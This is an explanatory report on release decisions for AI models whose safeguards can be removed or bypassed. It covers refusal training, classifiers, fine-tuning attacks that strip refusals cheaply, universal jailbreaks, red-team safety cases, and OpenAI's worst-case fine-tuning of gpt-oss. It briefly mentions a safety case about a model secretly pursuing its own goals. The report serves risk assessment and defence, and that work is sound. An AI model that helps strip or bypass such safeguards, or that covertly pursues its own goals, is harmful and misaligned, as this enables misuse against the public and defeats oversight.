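# Deployment decisions for AI models whose safeguards can be removed or bypassed

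## Inherent risk, safeguards and the release decision

In AI development, a safeguard is anything that makes a model harder to use for harm. It may be part of the model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or it may operate outside the model, such as a filter that blocks an answer before it reaches the user. Developers need safeguards because the abilities that make a model useful to a biologist or a programmer can also help someone produce a pathogen or break into a network, and nobody has found a way to fully prevent the harmful uses without losing some of the beneficial ones.

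AI companies already rely on safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by Bengio, Clare and colleagues written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes several companies that did so in 2025. After pre-release testing, the companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Whether that was sensible depends on how well the safeguards hold up, since users can remove some and bypass others with prompts.

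### What the safeguards are made of

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output, and they hold everything it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through a service it controls, as Anthropic does with Claude. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said that some companies control your dealings with the helper, while other helpers "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

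People have good reasons to want a model whose weights they can download. With the weights on their own machines, they can keep sensitive data in-house, study how the model works, or adapt it to a language that large developers neglect. The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

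In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests in general. This safeguard is fragile because the knowledge needed to answer mostly stays in the weights, and further fine-tuning on different examples can undo the refusal training. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers, and the service blocks any that it flags as harmful.

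*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, groups safeguards by whether they are inside or outside the model. Those inside come from refusal training and from leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which is meant to prevent the model from learning hazardous knowledge it could reveal. Those outside include classifiers and other filters, as well as procedures such as identity checks and account bans. Developers of hosted models usually combine these safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a mix of training, content classifiers and enforcement of usage rules.

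A safeguard's location determines who controls it. The developer runs the classifier on a hosted model, while anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. Safeguards trained into the weights are included in the download, but users can retrain the model to remove them.

### Risk with and without the safeguard

Safety engineers have long approved machines that would be unacceptable without their safeguards. They define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), engineers first try to eliminate hazards, then reduce the risk from those that remain. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

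Release decisions for AI models need to distinguish inherent risk from residual risk. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose if it were available with no working safeguards. Residual risk is what remains after subtracting the risk that the safeguards can be shown to prevent. The tolerance threshold is the level of risk above which a developer or regulator will not accept a release. If the inherent risk is already below the threshold, how robust the safeguards are hardly matters for this decision. If it is above, the decision depends on whether the safeguards reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level.

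A microwave oven is a household example of a machine that would be too dangerous to approve without its safeguard. Microwaves heat body tissue the same way they heat food, and exposure to high levels can burn skin or cause cataracts, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's consumer advice, *Microwave Ovens*. The federal performance standard, eCFR's *Microwave ovens*, limits leakage at any point 5 centimeters or more from the oven's surface to 1 milliwatt per square centimeter before sale and 5 milliwatts per square centimeter afterwards. Nobody would approve an oven that ran with its door open. The oven is acceptable because a safety interlock stops the microwaves when the door opens.

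Because approval depends on the interlock, much of the standard deals with how an interlock might fail. Every oven needs at least two interlocks, at least one of which must be out of reach of any part of the body and of any straight object 10 centimeters long. Neither a single broken component nor servicing may disable them all. If a required interlock fails, a monitor must shut the oven down and keep it off until somebody repairs it.

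A safeguard can justify accepting a risk above the threshold only if it works when it is needed. FDA's notice to manufacturers, *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, describes an oven in which a connector slipped off its terminal, touched the next one and welded itself in place. This cut every interlock out of the circuit, so the oven ran with its door open and caused an excessive exposure. The interlocks would presumably have passed a test at the factory, but an estimate of residual risk that assumed they would always work would have been wrong for that oven.

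The comparison is weaker for deliberate tampering. The oven standard guards against fingers, wires, wear and careless repair, but it doesn't require an interlock that can withstand an owner with a screwdriver. It relies instead on a printed warning not to tamper. Regulators could reasonably accept that because an owner who ignores the warning mostly endangers his own household. But someone who defeats an AI model's safeguards may intend to hurt others, and may then give the altered model to anyone who asks.

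In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to estimate a model's "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between the model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger.

### Removal and bypass

Removal means changing the model itself so that a safeguard no longer works. It requires access to the weights or to a service for modifying them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, through fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is how much effort removal takes when the attacker has the weights, and the model in that experiment had very little.

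A copy of a model with its safeguards removed stays that way, and whoever made it can publish it. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users therefore don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and everyone else can download the result. On Hugging Face, the main public library of models, CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under a search term for versions with their refusals removed. This count of search results doesn't measure how capable those models are, but it shows that finding one takes no expertise.

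A bypass, or jailbreak, gets a harmful answer from a model whose safeguards are still in place. It doesn't change the weights, so the model still refuses users who don't know the method. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, which makes it more useful for a long and difficult project than a narrow one that works on only a few. If the model is hosted, the developer may notice the bypass, block it for everyone and close the account behind it. Safeguards on open-weight models can be bypassed as well as removed, and Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to use these models to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

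Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights, so safeguards can be removed from hosted models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a fine-tuning attack that worked on both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, and concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental vulnerability untouched. This overstates the similarity, because a developer that sells fine-tuning still runs the customer's altered version on its own machines, so it can keep its classifiers in place and cut the customer off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes the stronger argument that the problem exists in both settings, but removal takes far fewer resources when the weights are public, and nobody can then reverse it.

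### Deliberate and accidental misuse

Accidental misuse is harm caused by users or downstream developers who did not mean to defeat a safeguard. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its own harmless records and, without checking, ship a product that refuses less often than the original. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training this way, and Tse and colleagues report the same effect from benign, commonly used datasets. Users may also bypass safeguards by accident when they write in their own language, since Bengio and colleagues note findings that chatbots more often take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

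Safeguards can also be disabled by accident, as microwave oven regulators found. After incidents in which miswired ovens kept running with the door open, HHS's *Open Door Operation of Microwave Ovens as a Result of Oven Miswiring* urged manufacturers to consider designs that prevent such miswiring or stop a miswired oven from running with its door open. Either design was worth having, even though a determined tamperer could presumably get around it, because the people who miswired the ovens did so by accident.

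How much credit a safeguard deserves can depend on who is using the model. Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless", which is close to right for a skilled attacker. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that users can trivially disable a filter that comes with downloadable weights, but considers it useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for companies building products on the model. A developer can therefore reasonably credit the filter with stopping accidents, but not with stopping a weapons program.

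### What survives under each form of access

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Hosted model that customers may fine-tune | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Holds, unless a user supplies the missing material | Mostly holds, though a customer might train the knowledge back in | Among the most durable, though users can retrain the model or supply the missing material |
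| Refusal training | Holds until someone finds a bypass | Customers can remove it, or wear it down by accident | Anyone with modest skill can remove it cheaply |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Hold until someone finds a bypass | Can stay in place, because the developer still runs the model | Work only for users who leave them on |
| Identity checks, monitoring, account bans | Available | Available | Gone once a user runs a private copy |
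| Repairing or withdrawing the model | Possible for all users at once | Possible for all users at once | Existing copies stay as they are unless their holders update them |

The two hosted columns assume that the weights stay secret. Anyone who stole them would have everything in the last column, possibly for a more capable model than any that developers have published. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

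### The condition for release

If a model is too dangerous without its safeguards, what must be true of the safeguards before a developer may release it?

Safeguards have to bring the residual risk below the threshold among the people who will actually have the model, some of whom will work hard to defeat them, and keep it there for as long as those people have it. The developer of a hosted model can watch for new bypasses and switch the service off if necessary. Once the weights are published, the developer can't monitor the model this way and nobody can recall the copies, so safeguards in an open-weight model have to withstand removal methods invented after release.

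The safety of a release also has to be demonstrated. Other safety-critical industries usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given operating environment. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI tend to focus on deployment and neglect the design decisions before it and the monitoring after it. The operating environment matters just as much. An argument that a hosted model is safe behind its classifiers doesn't apply to the same model's downloadable weights, because whoever downloads them chooses the environment.

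Withholding model weights also has drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models, even with safeguards, might enable acute misuse if developers released them with open weights, and that keeping other models closed might significantly hinder open science or concentrate power. The release decision also involves marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If thousands of people have already downloaded an equally capable model, releasing another may add little risk.

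Tse and colleagues nevertheless set a strict condition for full open-weight release, which is notable because Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind their framework, is a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own models. They would allow such a release only where the residual risk is broadly acceptable both for the model as released and for later modified versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. In effect, refusals that fine-tuning can remove do not count as protection against deliberate misuse, so the risk must be broadly acceptable without them. Where risks are tolerable only with mitigations, they recommend a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the evaluation of its weights continues.

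## How a removable safeguard changes the risk calculation

A short formula gives a rough estimate of the residual risk of a release:

added harm = N × b × (s1 − s0) × H

N is the number of people who would try to cause a particular kind of harm in a year, and b is the share of them who get past the model's safeguards. Their chance of success is s1 with the model's full help and s0 without it, so the model adds s1 − s0. H is the harm from one success.

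This formula is similar to those that professional risk analysts use, but simpler. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. They estimate the result first without AI and then with it. Adding b to the formula separates the effect of the safeguards from everything else.

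The following example uses invented numbers and counts successful attacks, leaving out H because it is the same throughout. Suppose 1,000 people a year would attempt some attack, and the model's help raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%, or by 0.5 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model adds 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 successful attacks a year. If the tolerance threshold is 0.5 added successes a year, the release is acceptable only if b is at most 0.5 / 5 = 10%.

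| Release | b | Added successes per year | Within the threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 100% | 5 | No |
| Hosted model | 5% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Open-weight model on the first day | 2% | 0.1 | Yes |
| Open-weight model after someone shares a stripped copy | 90% | 4.5 | No |

On the first day, the open-weight model looks safer than the hosted one, because in this example fewer people can retrain a model than can find a prompt that works. Then somebody publishes a copy with the safeguards removed, and most of the 1,000 people find it. This puts the open-weight model at nine times the threshold, although neither the original model nor the group of people who want to misuse it has changed. A test before release could have measured the 2% perfectly and still led to the wrong release decision.

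### One person can do the work for everyone

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four types. Ordinary users don't alter the weights and depend on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model with public software and modest computing power. Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a model fully and build it into larger systems. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of an AI developer.

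Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 people in the example are ordinary users and the other 20, who belong to the more capable types, can remove the safeguards on the first day. b stays at 2% if all 20 keep their altered copies to themselves, but if one of them publishes a copy, the other 980 only have to download it. The average skill of the attackers therefore matters much less than the skill of the most capable person who is willing to share a copy.

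That person doesn't have to be one of the 1,000. A hobbyist might remove a model's refusals because he finds them annoying, then post the result for others who feel the same way. N doesn't include him, because he doesn't want to hurt anyone, but his post raises b for everyone counted in N.

The jump to 90% depends on ordinary users being able to run the stripped copy. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. If at most 100 of the 1,000 could run the copy, b would stay within the 10% limit. But this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper and largely disappears if someone offers the stripped copy as a service.

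Someone who has the weights can also train the model further on the harmful task, which raises s1 as well as b. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning. If such training doubled the model's contribution to one percentage point, the shared copy would add 9 successes a year instead of 4.5.

### How strong the safeguard would have to be

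Solving the formula for b gives the largest share of attackers who can get past the safeguards before the release exceeds the threshold T:

maximum b = T ÷ (N × (s1 − s0) × H)

In the example this is 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. Murray and colleagues recommend that developers reason in this direction, translating their overall threshold into a threshold for each scenario, working out how much protection the scenario requires, and comparing that with the measured strength of their safeguards. If the threshold of 0.5 has to cover five equally serious kinds of attack, each gets 0.1, and b can be no more than 2%. The hosted model, at 5%, would meet the 10% limit but fail this one.

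The requirement also gets stricter as models improve. If a more capable model added five percentage points to each attacker's chance of success, it would cause 50 added successes without safeguards, and b could be no higher than 1%. A developer whose models improved while its safeguards stayed equally effective would eventually exceed the threshold.

At the other extreme, a model that adds 0.05 percentage points or less stays within the threshold even if everyone gets past its safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the argument for releasing such a model an inability safety case, because it relies on what the model can't do. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a safety case based on the model's safeguards instead.

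For open weights, estimating how likely a stripped copy is to appear is more useful than setting a maximum value of b, because b is likely to jump when one does. Let q be the chance that a stripped copy circulates throughout the year. The expected number of added successes is 0.1 × (1 − q) + 4.5 × q, which stays within 0.5 only if q is about 9% or less. The developer would therefore have to be at least 91% confident that nobody will publish a working stripped copy. If 20 people were able to publish one and decided independently, each could have no more than about a 0.5% chance of doing so.

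That requirement covers only one year, but the weights stay available for much longer. A safeguard that stops ordinary users but not professional teams doesn't meet it, let alone one as cheap to remove as Llama 2-Chat's.

### Repair, withdrawal and the value of waiting

The same kind of jump can occur with a hosted model when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because other people can then use it without the skill needed to find it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers publicly known universal jailbreaks that preserve the model's abilities to be the most salient form of the biological weapons threat. However, the developer of a hosted model can repair the safeguard.

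Suppose that b for the hosted model is normally 5% but rises to 90% while a published bypass works. The model then adds successes at a rate of 0.25 a year in normal times and 4.5 a year during the bypass. To keep the year's total within 0.5 added successes, the developer must limit the time that bypasses work to about 21 days. A single three-week bypass would use nearly all of that time, and with three bypasses a year, the developer would have about a week to notice and repair each one.

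This calculation assumes that attackers benefit immediately. If their project is slow, the developer has more time to cut off access, and an attacker who loses access after ten days may not have learned enough to finish. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and says it is less confident in its safeguards if that is possible.

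*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hosted model whose safeguards suddenly stop working. With the paper's example settings, the annual rate of harm takes three months to exceed the threshold. The hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, well before that point. But the paper describes the one-month limit as arbitrary, and a month would be far too long if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

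If no repair works, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in 2026 after a government directive. According to the company's statement on Simon Willison's blog, the directive seemed to concern a suspected bypass. Anthropic later restored access worldwide.

As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can't close a model after publishing its weights. It can still open a closed model later, which is a reason to wait before publishing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model adds the full 0.5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, which would mean 4.5 added successes a year, and a 90% chance that it adds nothing. If it publishes the weights immediately and a copy without safeguards circulates for five years, the expected number of added successes is 10% × 5 × 4.5 = 2.25.

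Now suppose the developer hosts the model for a year, finds out whether it is dangerous, and publishes the weights only if it isn't. If it is dangerous, the model stays hosted for all five years, so the expected number is 10% × 5 × 0.25 = 0.125. This approach delays the benefits of open weights by a year, and there is a 90% chance that the delay turns out to have been unnecessary.

Waiting is worth less if a developer learns little about the danger from a year of hosting, or if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Waiting is still practical, though. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then more broadly through a hosted service. Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

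### From red-team results to an estimate

So far b has been an invented number, but a developer can get evidence about it from red-teaming, which means paying people to try to defeat the safeguards before criminals do. Clymer and colleagues show how a safety case could use red-teaming results to estimate residual risk. Their hypothetical developer hosts a model that is too capable for an inability case and is worried about novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

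Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the model. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve that relates time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

When testers would have lost an account, the developer tells them so and adds a time penalty to their results. It doesn't ban the account, because that would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

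Clymer and colleagues use time where the simpler formula uses b. They assume that safeguards protect people mainly by making misuse slower, so that more attackers give up before they succeed. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year and D is the damage from a success. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how much time different attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model available, then subtracts R with no model available, to find how much the release adds to R.

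The red team's results change p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests per day and needs r answers, an unprotected model takes r/Q days. Getting past the safeguards for those r answers takes an additional E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice needs 200 answers and can use four a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 50 days. If the red team needed 100 days to get past the safeguards for all 200 answers, the novice would need 150 days in total. If hardly any novices would keep going that long, the safeguards have eliminated most of the risk.

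An attacker who relies on narrow jailbreaks has to keep finding new ones, so E(r) grows with the number of requests. A universal jailbreak takes time to find, but the attacker can then reuse it for the remaining requests. If someone publishes it, E(r) falls almost to zero for everyone who can find it, and the residual risk rises toward the inherent risk. Publishing a copy of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed has the same effect.

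The example covers only hosted models, because part of its argument is that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

Most of the other inputs are expert guesses:

| Input | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| Damage from a success | Expert judgment |
| How long attackers will persist | Expert judgment |
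| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgment |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Expert judgment, informed by tests of the model's capabilities |
| Number of requests an attacker makes per day | Expert judgment, informed by tests of the model's capabilities |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurements, with adjustments and extrapolation |

Even the measured input depends on who tests the safeguards and how. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's makeup, instructions, tools and number of attack rounds can all change the results, and they warn that finding no problem doesn't show that the risk is low. Clymer and colleagues try to compensate by making the test harder for the safeguards. They would hire testers who are more skilled than the average novice and own no shares in the company, pay them for success, and let them start with the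 easiest requests. Testing would also continue after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks.

A safeguard can also be strong in tests but not running in practice, and a red-team test of a classifier can't account for conversations that the classifier never screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. During this period, Anthropic judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible."

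Anthropic also exempts some vetted users from the classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. These exemptions have a legitimate purpose, but an attacker who got hold of an exempt account wouldn't need a jailbreak. An estimate of b should therefore include the chance that an attacker gets such an account.

A safety case is useful only if it can affect the deployment decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a safety case about a different risk, that a model might secretly pursue its own goals. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a conclusion.

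### Deciding with uncertain numbers

A skeptic could object that these estimates are too uncertain to justify either releasing a model or withholding it. If N in the worked example could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the maximum b could be anywhere from 100%, which requires no safeguards, to 1%, which requires almost perfect ones. A developer that wanted to release the model could choose a low N.

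People who build such models admit much of this. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters." In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of cyberattack and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of these attacks, and the experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage varied far more than their estimates of the chance of success.

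The structure of a risk model can also be wrong. The method behind the cyberattack models doesn't account for more people trying an attack when it is more likely to succeed. This matters for open weights because a copy with its safeguards removed could attract new attackers, raising N as well as b. Murray and colleagues say that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme events.

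Subject experts may not be the best people to estimate the missing numbers, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, people with strong forecasting records predicted the results of a trial of AI help with laboratory work more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did.

A developer that declares the residual risk acceptable has already assumed something about how many people would try to cause harm and how much they could do, even if it never writes the assumptions down. Stating them as numbers lets other people see exactly where they disagree. It also makes mistakes easier to find, because a prediction that AI will increase damage tenfold is easier to test than a prediction of a "significant" increase. Evidence can also narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts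 of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw a trial's results and one another's estimates.

A very rough estimate may be enough for some decisions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical capabilities. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Even if the experts overestimated the increase tenfold, 120 expected deaths a year would still justify considerable spending on safeguards.

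Developers should also say how confident they are in the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as "this deployment poses no unacceptable risk", without telling the decision-maker how likely the claim is to be true. In the worked example, the hosted model adds 0.25 successes if the developer is right about its safeguards. If being wrong means that b is 90% all year, the developer must be at least 94% confident to keep the expected number at or below 0.5.

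When a stripped copy raises b from 2% to 90%, the added harm increases 45-fold as long as N, H and the model's contribution stay the same. Those are the most uncertain inputs, but their values don't affect the ratio. A developer can therefore compare two ways of releasing the same model with much more confidence than it can judge whether either is below the threshold.

To make that absolute judgment, the developer can repeat the calculation with pessimistic values. Clymer and colleagues caution that too much pessimism can cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly, so failing this test shouldn't automatically rule out a release. But if the model passes only with optimistic values, hosting it is much easier to defend than publishing its weights, because the developer can still change course if those values prove too optimistic.

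## What released weights can do once safeguards are stripped

Refusal training leaves most of a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything new. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 models before and after removing their safeguards. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the stripped versions answered up to 95%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons barely changed.

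### Cost and spread

In May 2026, the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software that automates the process and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, according to the newspaper's report, republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The software's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person can account for many downloads. Google called such removal a known challenge for all open models and said it tests its models rigorously before launch.

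NPR found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered with one common type of safeguard removal, up from about 600 in 2024. In its report, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News), Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, said that removing safeguards once took a senior data scientist, but anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Like the CBS News count, NPR's doesn't show how many people use these models or what for.

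A cheap laptop can't run the largest models, but anyone who can rent computing power can still remove their safeguards inexpensively. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that removing the safeguards from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, cost under $200 and cut its refusal rate to roughly 1%. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a much newer and more capable open-weight model. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary of an independent evaluation, reports that one tester spent under $500 and about ten hours reducing its refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its core capabilities. That account is second-hand, but the cost is in line with the earlier results.

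Removing safeguards sometimes damages the model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that one type of removal lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. Another type caused almost no loss. Developers therefore can't count on a stripped model being too damaged to use.

### What the stripped models do

*Guardrails Under Test* reports a trial in which Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two of the models had had their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

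Many open-weight models refuse unreliably even before anyone alters them. On *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest among open-weight models at 47.1%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6%. Removing safeguards from a model that seldom refuses changes little, so a small difference between the original and stripped versions doesn't show that the model is safe.

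A model's compliance also doesn't show whether its answers are correct. A stripped model that confidently gives an attacker the wrong instructions may delay him. To estimate the danger, a tester has to measure the model's ability as well as how often it complies.

There is little evidence about how people actually use stripped models, because developers can't monitor private copies. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended software for removing safeguards to another who wanted help with scam calls. It also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. These anecdotes show that criminals are interested in stripped models, but not how often the models help them succeed.

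### Why the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues combined willingness and ability in a single number:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. These questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge an attacker would need. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests the model answers, measured on a separate set of 283 biological, 312 chemical and 516 cyber questions. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability of the stripped model minus that of the original.

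The smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, scored around 55% on the biology questions. The largest, with 405 billion, scored about 85%. To see the effect of size alone, suppose that both models comply with 5% of dangerous requests before removal and 95% afterwards:

| Model | Accuracy | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
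| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The researchers measured effective capability below 0.05 for most of the original models, regardless of size, but it rose with size once the safeguards were removed. A developer that tested only the safeguarded versions would have found them almost equally harmless and missed most of the difference between its smallest and largest models. The gap between the original and stripped versions also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

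The formula is a crude measure. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random and complied with every request would score 0.25 for "dangerous capability". Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they overestimate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes. They also studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards built to resist tampering. The trend is better evidence that developers should test stripped models than of how dangerous any of these models was.

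### Testing the worst case before release

In worst-case testing, the developer removes a model's safeguards before release and measures what the model can do without them. In the earlier formula, the developer assumes that b, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, is 100% and tries to learn about s1, the chance of success with the model's full help.

Few developers seemed to test their models' dangerous capabilities under this kind of attack in mid-2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so. OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b that August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned a nearly finished version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

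The researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this attacker could do substantial further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to improve at biology and hacking.

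#### Biology

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while solving problems and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. The researchers then compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, that didn't refuse. They used four main tests:

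| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out what went wrong in protocols that aren't available online | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Below the experts and o3, above the other open-weight models |
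| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how relevant to creating a biological threat | 80% | One point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, similar to the other open-weight models |

The released version scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Testing only the released version would have missed an ability the model already largely had.

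SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

#### Cybersecurity

OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a system to find hidden text. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. It also used five simulated networks in which the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack.

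Training made little difference to the model's performance on cyber tasks. Its scores on the professional challenges stayed below o3's, and their slight rise was within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model failed every attempt without hints. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals couldn't improve its scores. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early.

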